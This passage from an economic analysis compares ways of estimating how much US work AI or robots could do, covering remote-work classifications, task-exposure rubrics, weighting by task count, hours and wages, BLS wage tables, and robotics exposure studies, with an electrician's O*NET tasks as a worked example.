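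Barnett's 34% does not confirm Dingel and Neiman's 37%, because the two figures have different units. Dingel and Neiman count jobs, so each occupation passes or fails as a whole and is weighted by the number of people who work in it. Barnett's article describes their figure, not quite correctly, as a share of occupations. Barnett counts task statements, each of them once, so an electrician's cost estimate can add to his total even though electricians add nothing to Dingel and Neiman's.

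Barnett also looked at whole occupations, where the resemblance disappears. Only about 13% of occupations have all five of their most important tasks labeled remote, and 18% have all of their top three. If all the remote tasks belonged to a third of occupations, which did nothing else, about a third of occupations would pass the top-five test. If remote tasks were scattered at random, about 0.5% would pass (0.34⁵). The actual 13% is well above random, so remote tasks do cluster, but most occupations that have some remote tasks also have important tasks that aren't remote.

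Barnett attributes the gap to the pandemic. Dingel and Neiman wanted to know what people could do from home in an emergency, when standards for an adequate service had dropped. Doctors saw patients by video, for example, and schools taught online. Dingel and Neiman's rule classifies 98% of the 8.8 million US teachers as able to work from home, which they thought sensible because so many schools were teaching online at the time.

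Recoding teachers as not remote lowers Dingel and Neiman's 37% to about 31%. That is still more than twice Barnett's 13%, so emergency standards can't explain the whole gap. The rest probably comes from how the methods treat doubtful cases and large occupations. Dingel and Neiman count an occupation as remote unless a survey answer rules it out, but an occupation fails Barnett's test if GPT-4o labels any one of five tasks as not remote. Barnett's 13% also weights every occupation equally, regardless of how many people work in it.

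Barnett's stricter standard seems the right one for AI forecasts. Video lessons were better than no lessons in April 2020, but that doesn't make teaching a class of six-year-olds a remote task in an ordinary year.

### What an "unexposed" label covers

The rubric by Eloundou and colleagues puts nearly all manual work in E0, the class for no exposure. One of its examples is adjusting, cleaning or repairing equipment after an inspection, which is E0 because more than half of the task needs "hands or other embodiment". But an E0 label doesn't show that a task is physical, because the class also includes tasks that need a high degree of human interaction, such as in-person demonstrations, and desk tasks that a language model can't speed up by half.

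E0 therefore covers at least two of the four properties as well as ordinary shortcomings of a 2023 chatbot. GPT-4 classified about 45% of tasks as E0, based on the shares that Mouchel and colleagues report for the other classes. This figure isn't an estimate of how much work is physical, and it should shrink as software improves, even if robots don't improve.

The same paper has an example of why a label should depend on the occupation as well as the activity. O\*NET lists the same general activity, executing sales or other financial transactions, for online merchants, who do it entirely by computer, and for gambling cage workers, who cash chips and checks across a counter at a casino. Eloundou and colleagues' annotators mostly didn't know which occupation an activity belonged to when they rated it.

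Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft made a cleaner set of physical labels for *Working with AI* (2025). They had GPT-5 mark each of 18,796 O\*NET tasks as physical if it requires touching or moving objects or people. According to Mouchel and colleagues, the Microsoft team validated the model's labels against human annotators.

These labels can be used to check how well exposure scores separate physical tasks from non-physical ones. Mouchel and colleagues found that when one task of each kind is drawn at random, the 2023 scores rate the non-physical one as more exposed about 82% of the time, counting ties as half. For their own newer indices, the figure is 87% to 92%. About a fifth of the physical tasks still received some exposure credit in the 2023 scores, so those scores err on physical tasks as well as non-physical ones.

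Other papers use a single label for all physical work. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) has a "physical and sensorimotor" category that covers bodily presence, manual dexterity, unstructured surroundings and direct contact with people, so a massage therapist and a roofer get the same label. *The Potential Impact of Disruptive AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (2025) uses a prompt that makes a language model label each task "physical" or "mental", with building a wooden chair as the example of a physical task. The prompt has no option for tasks that are both, such as finding out why half a house has lost power, which takes bodily movement and problem-solving.

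### Marking an electrician's 21 tasks

O\*NET's task list for electricians is short enough to mark by hand. In this table of shortened task statements, "yes" means that the task needs the property on any sensible reading, and "maybe" means that two careful people could disagree.

| Task | Body | Fine hand control | Changing site | In person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare sketches or follow blueprints to locate wiring | Maybe | No | Maybe | No |
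| Place conduit in walls and pull wires through it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Install or repair wiring from ladders or roofs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Use power tools, construction and testing equipment | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Assemble, install, test or maintain wiring and fixtures | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Connect wires to circuit breakers or transformers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keep one's license current | No | No | No | No |
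| Plan layouts from specifications and codes | No | No | No | No |
| Direct or train workers | Maybe | No | Maybe | Maybe |
| Test circuits with voltmeters and similar devices | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Diagnose faults with test equipment and hand tools | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe | No |
| Inspect systems for hazards and defects | Maybe | No | Maybe | No |
| Install ground leads and connect power cables | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
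| Advise management on hazardous equipment | No | No | No | Maybe |
| Repair or replace wiring and fixtures | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Make parts with hand tools | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Provide sketches or cost estimates | No | No | No | No |
| Keep records, write reports, order supplies | No | No | No | No |
| Fasten small boxes to walls | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dig trenches, move heavy objects | Yes | No | Yes | No |
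| Help in emergencies with lights, flares or vehicles | Yes | No | Yes | No |

If every statement counts once, the shares are as follows.

| Property | Clear cases only | Including every "maybe" |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a body | 12 of 21 (57%) | 16 of 21 (76%) |
| Needs fine hand control | 10 of 21 (48%) | 11 of 21 (52%) |
| Needs a changing site | 11 of 21 (52%) | 15 of 21 (71%) |
| Needs to be in person | 0 of 21 (0%) | 2 of 21 (10%) |

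Only four of an electrician's 21 tasks have "no" in every column: renewing the license, planning layouts, estimating costs and doing the office work. If all the doubtful cases count as needing a body or a face-to-face meeting, these four tasks are the remote ones, or 19%. If none of them do, nine tasks are remote, or 43%. An AI limited to desk work might do about a fifth of the job or more than two fifths, depending on how the five doubtful tasks are classified.

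The "changing site" column is less certain than it looks, because "electrician" covers different jobs. O\*NET's worker-reported titles include both "Inside Wireman" and "Paper Mill Electrician". Someone who maintains one mill for 20 years gets to know its equipment well, while a residential electrician works in a new house every few days. The Occupational Requirements Survey found that 58% of electricians have to drive for work, which suggests that a sizable minority work mostly at one site. O\*NET has one task list for all electricians, so the marks describe an average that may fit neither group.

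### How the doubtful cases move the total

The statement about blueprints joins two activities with "or". An electrician can prepare a sketch at a desk, but following a blueprint on site may mean noticing that a steel beam in a half-built room runs where the drawing puts the cable. Working out what to do doesn't require hands, but a person or device has to be there to see the beam. If an apprentice holds up a phone and an AI works out a new route from the picture, the AI has done most of this task without doing any drilling.

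Diagnosing a fault is harder to classify. Its O\*NET statement mentions test equipment and hand tools, so read literally, it describes a physical task. But a beginner can learn to touch a probe to a terminal in an afternoon, and the skill lies in knowing which terminal to try next and what the reading means. An AI could choose the tests while a helper carries them out. The diagnosis would then be remote, leaving only the probing as physical work, which O\*NET already counts under a separate statement about testing circuits.

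The published rules would classify this task in different ways. It fails Barnett's test because nobody can do all of it from home. It is physical under the rule in *Working with AI* because the probes touch things. Under Eloundou and colleagues' rubric, the answer depends partly on whether the hands are busy for more than half of the time. Mouchel and colleagues have their models split each task into two to five subtasks and label the whole task by the subtask that takes the most time. That approach handles mixed tasks best, if the model estimates the times accurately. Those times can vary widely. An old house with buried junction boxes could take hours of opening walls, while a tripping breaker in a new house could take a minute with a meter and some thought.

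Advice to customers raises a different problem, because O\*NET doesn't list it as a task for electricians. The nearest task is advising management on whether it could be dangerous to keep equipment running, which an electrician could do by phone after the inspection. An electrician could also use the phone and photographs to explain to a homeowner why an old fuse box should be replaced, although many homeowners would rather be shown the scorch marks in person. No task in the table clearly has to be done in person, yet 93% of electricians told O\*NET that they have face-to-face discussions every day. Those discussions happen during other tasks and hardly appear on the list, so any count of task statements will understate the in-person part of the work.

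Each doubtful statement moves an electrician's total by 1/21, or about five percentage points. The size of that step depends on how finely O\*NET divides the job. At least five of the statements describe installing something, while only one covers records, reports and ordering supplies. The same entry on O\*NET OnLine lists more general "detailed work activities", where installing electrical components is one activity but ordering materials and preparing reports are two. Counting activities instead of tasks would therefore give the same job a larger share of desk work.

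## Weighting tasks by number, time, employment or wages

Calculating a task share requires deciding how much each task counts, as well as marking tasks as desk work or physical work. If every task statement counts equally, renewing a license is as big a part of an electrician's job as connecting wires, but if tasks are weighted by hours, renewing a license is almost none of the job.

Whatever the choice, the task share S is a weighted average:

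S = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Each of the n tasks has a mark a, which is 1 if AI can do the task and 0 if it can't, and a weight w. (Some researchers allow marks in between, as exposure scores do.)

Most weights are calculated by multiplying some of four numbers: how many people work in the occupation, how many hours each of them works, what fraction of those hours the task takes, and the hourly wage. Suppose 1,000 electricians each work 2,000 hours a year for $35 an hour and spend 5% of their time estimating costs. Estimating then has a weight of 100,000 if tasks are weighted by hours, $3.5 million if by pay, and 50 if by jobs. If all tasks count equally, its weight is 1, regardless of the number of electricians.

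### Equal counting and the task-splitting problem

Counting every task equally requires no data beyond the task list, and it is the most literal reading of a phrase like "most tasks". Barnett used this method when he estimated for Epoch AI that 34% of O\*NET tasks can be done remotely.

The weakness of weighting tasks by number is that the result depends on how the list divides up the work. If a job has four desk tasks and four hand tasks, desk work is 50% of it. If the list then splits one hand task, "install wiring", into five (run the cable, fasten the boxes, strip the wires, connect the sockets and fit the covers), desk work falls to four tasks out of 12, or 33%, though the job is the same. Splitting a desk task into five instead would raise the share to 67%.

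Weighting tasks by hours keeps the shares the same when a task is split into smaller ones. If each of the original eight tasks took five hours a week and one is split into five, the five new tasks take five hours in total, and desk work is still 20 hours out of 40. The same is true of any weight for which the parts add up to the whole, such as pay.

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026), in *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, split O\*NET's 18,796 tasks into 23,850 smaller units by matching them to O\*NET's detailed work activities. The split is useful because a single task can combine different kinds of work. "Diagnose and repair heating systems" is one task on the original list, but the diagnosis is mostly reasoning and the repair is manual work in an unpredictable place. Still, giving every item equal weight could produce a different task share for the same economy depending on which list is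 used. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga weight their results by labor time, which avoids this problem provided that each task's hours are divided sensibly among its pieces.

Equal counting also ignores how many people do a task. Plumbers have more task statements than electricians but fewer workers, so each plumber has about 2.3 times the influence of each electrician. A watch repairer's task counts as much as a nurse's, although the country has 1,310 watch and clock repairers and 3.4 million registered nurses.

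### Weighting by importance

O\*NET's task list comes with importance ratings, which reflect what workers think matters. Weighting tasks by these ratings changes their shares very little, because most of the scores are close together. The seven electrician tasks in the first table above have scores from 68 to 83. Two of them, renewing the license and drawing up estimates, are clearly desk work. These two make up 28.6% of the seven when tasks are counted equally and 29.0% when they are weighted by importance.

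A coarser form of importance weighting gives core tasks more weight than supplemental ones, as Eloundou and colleagues did. This hardly matters for electricians, because 20 of their 21 tasks are core. Importance scores also make the result depend on how finely the work is divided into tasks. If a task with a score of 80 is split into five, each new task may well score about 80, and the same work would then count about five times as much.

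### Weighting by time

Hours are the most natural weight for a definition that refers to "human work". They give the license renewal an appropriately tiny weight, and they don't depend on what anyone earns. Since O\*NET doesn't record hours, Massenkoff and McCrory at Anthropic used Claude to estimate how long each task takes. Mouchel and colleagues instead use shares that two of them, Bouquet and Sheffi, derived from workers' answers about whether and how often they do each task.

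Frequency is a rough guide to time. If an electrician does eight one-minute circuit tests a day and digs one two-day trench a month, the tests take 2.8 hours over 21 working days and the trench takes 16, but frequency alone would give testing far more weight. Splitting tasks also distorts frequency weights, since a daily task that O\*NET divides into five counts as five daily tasks. Time shares estimated from frequency are probably better than equal counting, but they still depend partly on how finely O\*NET divides the work.

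Time weights also reflect the working day as it was before AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that if AI takes over 90% of a job, the other 10% could expand to fill the day. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, discusses this remark and warns against treating a job as a checklist of tasks to be crossed off one by one.

### A free choice that outweighs the data

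Even with good time shares, the total can depend on a free choice in how tasks are scored. Mouchel and colleagues show how much this can matter with δ, the credit they give to speed-ups that depend on unbuilt software or image understanding. The table gives the number of US workers, in millions, whose occupation scores above 0.5.

| Credit δ | 2023 benchmark (Eloundou and colleagues) | Calibrated index (Mouchel and colleagues) |
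|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 45.0 |

The benchmark count rises more than thirteenfold from top to bottom, and the newer count rises about fivefold. The benchmark is more sensitive because it puts 41.4% of tasks in the classes that δ affects, while the newer models put only 12% to 24% there when given news, research and workplace information.

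The cutoff at 0.5 makes the swings larger. In a hypothetical occupation where AI alone could speed up 30% of the work and unbuilt software another 50%, the score is 0.3 + 0.5δ, where δ is the weight given to the unbuilt software. Raising δ from 0.3 to 0.5 lifts the score from 0.45 to 0.55, so a modest change of opinion about software moves everyone in the occupation into the exposed group. A simple sum of exposed hours would rise by only a tenth of the occupation's time.

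Craft workers mostly aren't counted as exposed, whatever the value of δ. The hypothetical pipe installer never scores above 0.30, so a headcount of exposed workers leaves out his quotations and scheduling, though a sum of hours would include them. The newer index also shifts exposure towards higher-paid workers. At the usual δ of 0.5, it halves average exposure for the lowest-paid fifth of workers, from 0.177 to 0.086, but cuts it by only about a sixth for the highest-paid fifth.

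### Jobs against wages, with the same marks

Dingel and Neiman's list of occupations that people can do entirely at home covers 37% of US jobs and 46% of US wages. This nine-percentage-point gap comes from weighting alone, whereas most comparisons between studies change both the weights and the classification of tasks or occupations.

The two figures, 37% of jobs and 46% of wages, imply that home-workable jobs pay about 45% more on average than other jobs (46/37 divided by 54/63). Dingel and Neiman assumed that people in all occupations work the same hours. If people whose jobs can't be done from home work shorter hours, as many restaurant staff do, the true wage share of home-workable jobs is higher than 46%.

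The gap between the share of jobs that can be done from home and their share of wages varies by place. In San Jose, these jobs make up 51% of employment and 66% of wages, compared with 30% and 31% in McAllen, Texas. In a few industries, weighting by wages lowers the share. In health care it falls from 25% of jobs to 24% of wages, presumably because surgeons and nurses are well paid and have to be with their patients.

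Counting jobs treats people equally and matches how most readers would understand "most human work". Weighting by wages measures what employers will pay for a task. If AI makes a task slightly cheaper, the economy gains roughly in proportion to what it was spending on that task, so wages are the better guide to the effect of a small improvement. But wages also reflect licensing rules, bargaining power and the country where someone works. An hour of looking after a frail person pays roughly a fifth as much as an hour of legal advice, but it isn't obviously a fifth as valuable.

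### What a wage weight does to the trades

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), with data for May 2025, shows that a wage weight doesn't shrink every kind of manual work. In this table, an occupation's wage bill is its headcount times its mean annual wage.

| Occupation | Workers | Mean annual wage | Share of US jobs | Share of US wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
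| Electricians | 757,220 | $71,490 | 0.49% | 0.50% |
| Plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters | 465,840 | $72,170 | 0.30% | 0.31% |
| Carpenters | 670,090 | $65,630 | 0.43% | 0.41% |
| Car mechanics | 704,640 | $56,420 | 0.45% | 0.37% |
| Welders and related workers | 416,210 | $56,760 | 0.27% | 0.22% |
| Cooks | 2,651,090 | $37,080 | 1.70% | 0.91% |
| Lawyers | 754,500 | $185,840 | 0.49% | 1.29% |

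Electricians and plumbers earn slightly more than the US average of $69,770, so they count for slightly more by wages than by number of jobs. Cooks' share falls by almost half. There are nearly as many lawyers as electricians, but by wages lawyers count 2.6 times as much. Lawyers also count for more than cooks by wages, although there are three and a half times as many cooks.

The same pattern appears across the seven major groups that contain most manual work.

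| Major group | Share of US jobs | Share of US wage bill |
|---|---|---|
| Food preparation and serving | 8.8% | 4.7% |
| Transportation and material moving | 8.8% | 6.3% |
| Production | 5.5% | 4.1% |
| Construction and extraction | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| Building and grounds cleaning | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| All seven | 34.4% | 24.3% |

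Weighting by wages instead of jobs lowers manual work's share by ten percentage points. Construction and repair, which contain most of the crafts, account for only 0.6 of those points, and kitchen, warehouse, trucking, factory and cleaning work account for nearly all the rest. The choice between the two weights therefore matters much more to a forecaster who cares about whether AI can do a cook's job than to one who cares about a craft worker's.

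These figures leave out some physical work. The survey excludes self-employed people, including many independent carpenters and plumbers, and covers only a small part of agriculture. It also omits overtime pay. The figures overstate other physical work, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics usually calculates annual pay as the hourly wage times 2,080 hours, even for part-time workers. A waiter who works 20 hours a week is counted as if he worked 40, so the true wage share of food service is lower than 4.7%.

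### Where the boundary falls

Seven groups are a narrow definition of physical work. They leave out nurses, home health aides, hairdressers and police officers, and a desk-only AI couldn't do most of their work either. The next table shows what is left as more groups are removed step by step, which is a generous estimate of the work a desk-only AI could do.

| Occupations removed | Remaining share of jobs | Remaining share of wages |
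|---|---|---|
| The seven manual groups | 65.6% | 75.7% |
| Also health care, personal care and protective services | 49.7% | 59.5% |
| Also retail sales workers | 44.8% | 56.9% |
| Also teachers and other education staff | 38.9% | 51.3% |

Desk work easily passes a 50% threshold under either weight when only the seven manual groups are removed. In the other three rows, it passes only when weighted by wages. The last row comes fairly close to Dingel and Neiman's 37% of jobs and 46% of wages, despite a much cruder method. The groups are coarse. For example, they include airline pilots among the manual workers, and they don't count an electrician's paperwork hours as desk work.

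### Value added

The phrase "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's Charter could also mean value added, which is what a business sells minus what it buys from other businesses. Value added includes profits and rents as well as wages. For the crafts, it has one clear advantage over wages, because it counts the work of a plumber who owns a one-person firm and earns a profit but may pay himself no wage.

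Value added is hard to divide among tasks. If a restaurant sells $100 of meals made from $40 of ingredients, its value added is $60. Suppose $45 goes to staff and $15 to the landlord and owner. Weighting by wages divides the $45 among the staff's tasks. Weighting by value added also requires assigning the remaining $15 to tasks, and the accounts don't show whether it belongs to the cooking, the serving or the choice of menu.

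Official statistics usually report value added by industry, and each industry includes many occupations. Dingel and Neiman estimate that people could do 19% of jobs in the construction industry at home but none of the jobs in construction occupations, because building firms also employ estimators and bookkeepers. Spreading each industry's value added evenly over its workers would also give more weight to trades that work alongside expensive equipment. An electrician in a power station would count for more than one who wires houses, even if they did the same tasks.

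### Karnofsky's two clauses in a world of rich and poor countries

Karnofsky's test has a jobs clause and a wage clause, and meeting either is enough. The two clauses differ more across countries than within the United States, because rich countries have both higher wages and more desk jobs.

Dingel and Neiman estimated the share of jobs that can be done from home in 85 other countries by combining their American list with employment counts from the International Labour Organization (ILO). In countries with income per person below a third of the US level, this share may be only half that of the United States. Saltiel's estimates for ten developing economies range from 5% to 23%. Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond (2023) found a similar pattern for generative AI using ILO data on 48 countries. According to Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, they found that automation threatens 5.5% of employment in high-income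 countries and 0.4% in low-income ones.

A made-up world with two countries shows how this affects the test. The rich country has a fifth of the workers, who earn eight times as much on average as workers in the poor one. As in the United States, 37% of its jobs, accounting for 46% of its wages, can be done from home. In the poor country, the shares are 15% of jobs and 20% of wages. Worldwide, that makes 19% of jobs and 37% of wages. The same AI gets almost twice as far toward the threshold on the wage clause as on the jobs clause, so it would meet the wage clause first.

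However, an AI that can do only the jobs people could do entirely from home wouldn't meet either clause yet. The world's home-workable wage share is an average of the national shares, so it can't be higher than the highest of them. If 46% is typical of rich countries, the AI falls short on wages too. It would also need to do part of the work in other occupations, which on a strict reading wouldn't count toward the jobs clause.

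"Home-workable" is also a poor stand-in for desk work in countries with many small farms. Dingel and Neiman mention a study of 57 countries by Gottlieb, Grobovsek and Poschke, who pointed out that a family farm can keep running under a stay-at-home order. Counting farm jobs as home-workable substantially raises the share of home-workable jobs in some poor countries, but farm work is still physical. Farmers who own their land also earn no wage, so they may count toward the jobs clause but not the wage clause.

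### Unpaid work

Unpaid housework and care, which O\*NET leaves out, have no weight in any of these figures. If two neighbors who each look after their own children paid each other to do it instead, the childcare would gain a weight in jobs and in wages. Even some paid care is missing from the American data, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics survey leaves out people whom private households employ directly, such as nannies.

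Only weighting by time can include unpaid work without inventing a price for it. Including it could change task shares substantially, since much of it is physical. If someone does 40 hours a week of paid desk work and 20 hours of cooking, cleaning and childcare, desk work makes up 100% of their work by the usual count, which covers only paid hours, and 67% if all 60 hours count. A definition that refers to "human work" might reasonably include all 60 hours, but "economically valuable work" is harder to read that way.

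### The estimates against a 50% threshold

Several published estimates fall on either side of the halfway mark, which is the usual meaning of "most".

| Estimate | What it covers | Weight | Over 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% (Epoch AI) | Tasks that a person can do remotely | Equal | No |
| 37% (Dingel and Neiman) | Occupations that people can do entirely at home | Employment | No |
| 46% (Dingel and Neiman) | The same occupations | Wages | No |
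| 40% (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga) | Desk tasks within reach of current AI, with no legal or professional barrier | Time | No |
| 57% (McKinsey) | Work that current AI and robots could in theory automate | Time | Yes |
| About 67% (McKinsey) | Non-physical work | Time | Yes |

The last two figures come from McKinsey's 2025 report *Agents, robots, and us*. Fortune (2025) gives the 57%, which the report rounds to "more than half" of US work hours, and Robotics & Automation News (2025) gives the two-thirds.

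The increase from 37% to 46% comes entirely from weighting by wages instead of jobs. The three time-weighted estimates, 40%, 57% and 67%, all cover the United States, so they differ almost entirely because of classification. Their 27-point range is three times the 9-point increase from switching to wages. The small gap between 34% and 37% reflects both weights and classification.

Weighting by hours does not explain why McKinsey's figures are so much higher than Dingel and Neiman's 37%. For home-workable jobs to make up 37% of jobs and 57% of hours, the people in them would have to work more than twice as long as everyone else. Even if they worked 25% longer, their share of hours would be only 42%.

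Part of the difference is that Dingel and Neiman's method doesn't count desk tasks in occupations that fail their test. If AI also did those tasks, it would pass 50% of US wages once they made up about 7% of pay in the excluded occupations. Weighted by jobs, they would have to make up about 21% of the work in those occupations to reach 50%, or 28% if teaching doesn't count as home-workable. Electricians might reach that, since between 19% and 43% of their task statements describe remote work. Cooks and cleaners, who are far more numerous, have much less desk work.

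## Deciding when a physical task counts as automated

Researchers can usually agree on whether to mark a desk task 1 or 0, because software that drafts one cost estimate well can draft thousands more for almost nothing. Physical work is harder to mark. A robot that welds a joint in a laboratory may fail on a differently shaped joint, or may cost several times as much as a welder. Whether welding gets a 1 depends on what "can do" means, and researchers use at least four standards, listed from loosest to strictest.

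1. Relatedness: the task uses abilities that roboticists are trying to build.
2. Demonstration: a robot has done the task somewhere.
3. Cost: a robot does the task for no more than a person costs.
4. Ordinary use: firms or households routinely have robots do the task.

Less work generally qualifies at each step down the list, but there are exceptions. A firm may run a robot at a loss during a pilot, or pay extra for one to do work that could kill a person.

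Definitions of advanced AI mostly use the stricter standards. Karnofsky's jobs and wages test and Hendrycks and colleagues' "Replacement AI" both use the cost standard, and Garfinkel's "near-complete automation" seems to require ordinary use. The word "outperform" in OpenAI's Charter could refer to performance in a demonstration or to cost.

### Jobs that use the abilities roboticists are building

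In *How exposed is work to robotics?*, Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) apply the relatedness standard to 774 occupations. They used a language model to condense 78 academic, industry and government documents on robotics into 16 capabilities, such as grasping, using tools, moving over terrain and sensing touch. A second model rated how closely each capability relates to each of O\*NET's 52 abilities, from 0 (unrelated) to 4 (strongly related). It rated each of the 832 pairs 20 times, five times each as a robotics engineer, an occupational therapist, an industrial engineer and a safety inspector.

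After scaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1, they add up each ability's 16 ratings to get its relatedness, R. Spatial orientation has the highest, at 11.75 out of a possible 16. Manual dexterity has 7.00, finger dexterity 4.51 and written expression 0.31. An occupation's exposure is the average R of its abilities, weighted by how much it uses each one:

exposure = sum of (R × importance × level) ÷ sum of (importance × level)

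Importance is O\*NET's rating of how much an ability matters in the job, and level is its rating of how much of that ability the job requires. Each is divided by its maximum. Suppose a job uses only manual dexterity, with a combined weight of 0.4, and written expression, with a weight of 0.1. Its exposure is (7.00 × 0.4 + 0.31 × 0.1) ÷ 0.5, or about 5.7. If the weights are swapped, it is about 1.6.

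The last step rescales the scores so that 0 is the average occupation and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Pile-driver operators score highest, at 2.11, and university teachers of foreign languages score lowest, at −2.38. The next table gives averages for some of the 22 job families, alongside an older index of how closely the same jobs relate to language models.

| Job family | Relatedness to robots | Relatedness to language models |
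|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | +1.12 | −1.33 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | +1.07 | −0.96 |
| Transportation and material moving | +1.01 | −0.73 |
| Production | +0.98 | −0.80 |
| Installation and repair | +0.92 | −0.84 |
| Food preparation and serving | +0.22 | −0.77 |
| Health care practitioners | +0.06 | +0.12 |
| Computer and mathematical | −1.11 | +1.45 |

Construction is the family most related to robots and least related to language models. Across all 22 families, the two rankings are nearly reversed, with a rank correlation of −0.93.

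The prompt told the model to assume that the robot already has the capability, and to ignore feasibility, cost, reliability and regulation. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a robot can do the job now or will be able to soon, and Sartor and colleagues call the index an upper bound. They also say to read it only as a ranking, because language models tend to put such ratings in the right order but at the wrong level. A score of +1.12 therefore doesn't show what percentage of construction work robots could do.

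One robustness check recalculated the index's ranking of occupations with each capability removed in turn. Removing dexterous in-hand manipulation moved occupations by an average of only 1.2 percentile points. This suggests that the ranking is stable, but also that the index is far from measuring automation. A robot with no fine hand control could do very little of an electrician's work, yet the electrician's place in the ranking would probably hardly change. The method treats capabilities as separable, so it can't represent a task that needs several at once, such as reaching into a ceiling from a ladder, feeling for a cable and keeping one's balance.

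Counting every robot-related task as automated is too loose a standard for a useful task share, because most manual work would count before any robot had done it.

### Tasks that a robot has done somewhere

In Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), Russell Legate-Yang and Maxim Massenkoff rated what existing robots can do. They define robots as autonomous physical machines that sense and act, including self-driving cars and robot arms. According to 최's Korean news report on the study, *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (2026), their data cover about 900 US occupations and 19,000 tasks, weighted by working time and employment.

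They graded each physical task by how orderly a place has to be for a robot to do it there.

| Where a robot can do the task | Example of the setting |
|---|---|
| Nowhere yet | None |
| Only in a place designed for robots | A factory assembly line |
| Also in an orderly place where people work | A warehouse |
| Also in a place that changes unpredictably | A public street |

This four-step scale grades tasks by the setting in which a robot can do them itself. It is easy to confuse with the E0 to E3 classes that Eloundou and colleagues use for language models, which describe what a chatbot would need to speed up a person's work. The same task can get very different grades on the two scales. For example, loading a truck is E0, or unexposed, for a language model, but a robot can do it in a warehouse.

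Physical tasks make up 46% of US working hours. Robots can do 74% of that physical work in at least one kind of setting, or 34% of all working hours (0.46 × 0.74). The 46% is in line with the occupation counts in the previous section, which ranged from about a third to half of jobs, depending on whether care work counts as physical.

The 74% is easy to overinterpret because a task counts towards the total even if a robot can do it only on a line designed for that purpose. Anthropic describes the settings as mostly limited. Electricians work in customers' houses, which, unlike factories, won't be rebuilt to suit a robot.

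The ratings are also estimates. 中村 (2026), in *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか*, a Japanese commentary on the study, points out that Claude did much of the work, including analyzing the jobs and estimating times, abilities and costs. For some tasks the study inferred what robots can do from examples of similar tasks, so its standard is a little looser than "a robot has done this".

Driving and warehouse jobs are highly exposed to today's robots, while nursing and general repair are not. Workers in exposed jobs are more likely to be men and tend to have less education and lower pay. Anthropic estimates that in a typical year, robots have become able to do about 2% of the physical work they couldn't do the year before. Over the past 50 years, wages and employment fell further in the more exposed jobs. This is some evidence that the exposure index is valid, though many of those jobs were presumably in factories,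 which also lost work to imports.

About 80% of working time in the study is exposed to robots or language models. This figure is not directly comparable with the thresholds in task-share definitions because it combines two different measures. The robot portion counts work that a machine can do in some setting, while the language model portion usually counts work that a person could do faster with a model's help.

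At least eight percentage points of the remaining 20% must be non-physical work, because only 12% of hours are physical tasks that no robot can do anywhere (46% minus 34%). Anthropic describes the unexposed work as highly interpersonal or as requiring physical skills that today's robots lack.

### Why the two studies disagree about repair work

Installation and repair is one of the most robot-related families in Sartor and colleagues' index, at +0.92, but general repair is one of Anthropic's two examples of work that robots can barely do. The two studies disagree mostly because they treat difficulty differently.

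Repair work takes a lot of manual dexterity. This raises its score in the relatedness index, because many robot capabilities involve handling objects and the prompt assumes the robot has them. It lowers the score in Anthropic's study, because existing robots have poor dexterity. Roughly, the relatedness index identifies jobs that would be affected if robotics research succeeded, while Anthropic's study identifies jobs that robotics already affects.

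O\*NET's abilities describe an occupation as a whole. A sewing machine operator and a repairer have similar ability profiles because both need steady hands, good depth perception and control over tools. But the operator repeats similar movements at one machine, while the repairer might fix a boiler in the morning and a door in the afternoon. The grades of setting capture some of this difference, which the abilities data don't record.

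Anthropic found that robots can do little general repair even in highly controlled environments, so changing work sites can't be the only reason repair is hard to automate. In a workshop, a robot wouldn't have to find the boiler, but it would still have to work out what was wrong and free a corroded bolt without breaking it.

*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) also puts maintenance, construction and agriculture at the bottom. Schaal scored about 19,000 O\*NET tasks on features that should matter according to Moravec's paradox, including how much tacit knowledge a task takes and how much data exists to learn it from. The index is theoretical and uses no evidence from actual robots, so it supports Anthropic's result on repair only loosely. It does show that a ranking of the trades can reverse once an index accounts for difficulty.

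### Doing it for no more than a person costs

Legate-Yang and Massenkoff then estimated the cost of having a robot do as much work in a year as a person, including purchase, installation, maintenance, electricity and human supervision. By this standard, robots are competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks. Like the 34%, this share is weighted by working time.

About 460 of every 1,000 hours Americans work are physical. Robots could do 340 of those hours in at least one setting, but they would cost no more than a person for only three. A definition that requires robots to match human cost therefore counts 99% fewer hours as automated than one that requires only a demonstration.

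Robots with cameras and AI can weld, but a welder also moves large parts into position, climbs ladders and checks the finished joint. 최 reports that automating this work too would bring the total cost to about five times that of a person. At the average US welder's pay of $56,760, that would be more than $280,000 a year.

Robots can do 97% of packing tasks, and packing is one of the few kinds of work where they are competitive on cost. The high share helps because an employer whose robot does only 60% of a job pays for the robot and still needs someone on site for the rest. The employer may be able to combine the remaining tasks from several jobs into one, but that is easier with ten packers in a warehouse than with one welder on a bridge.

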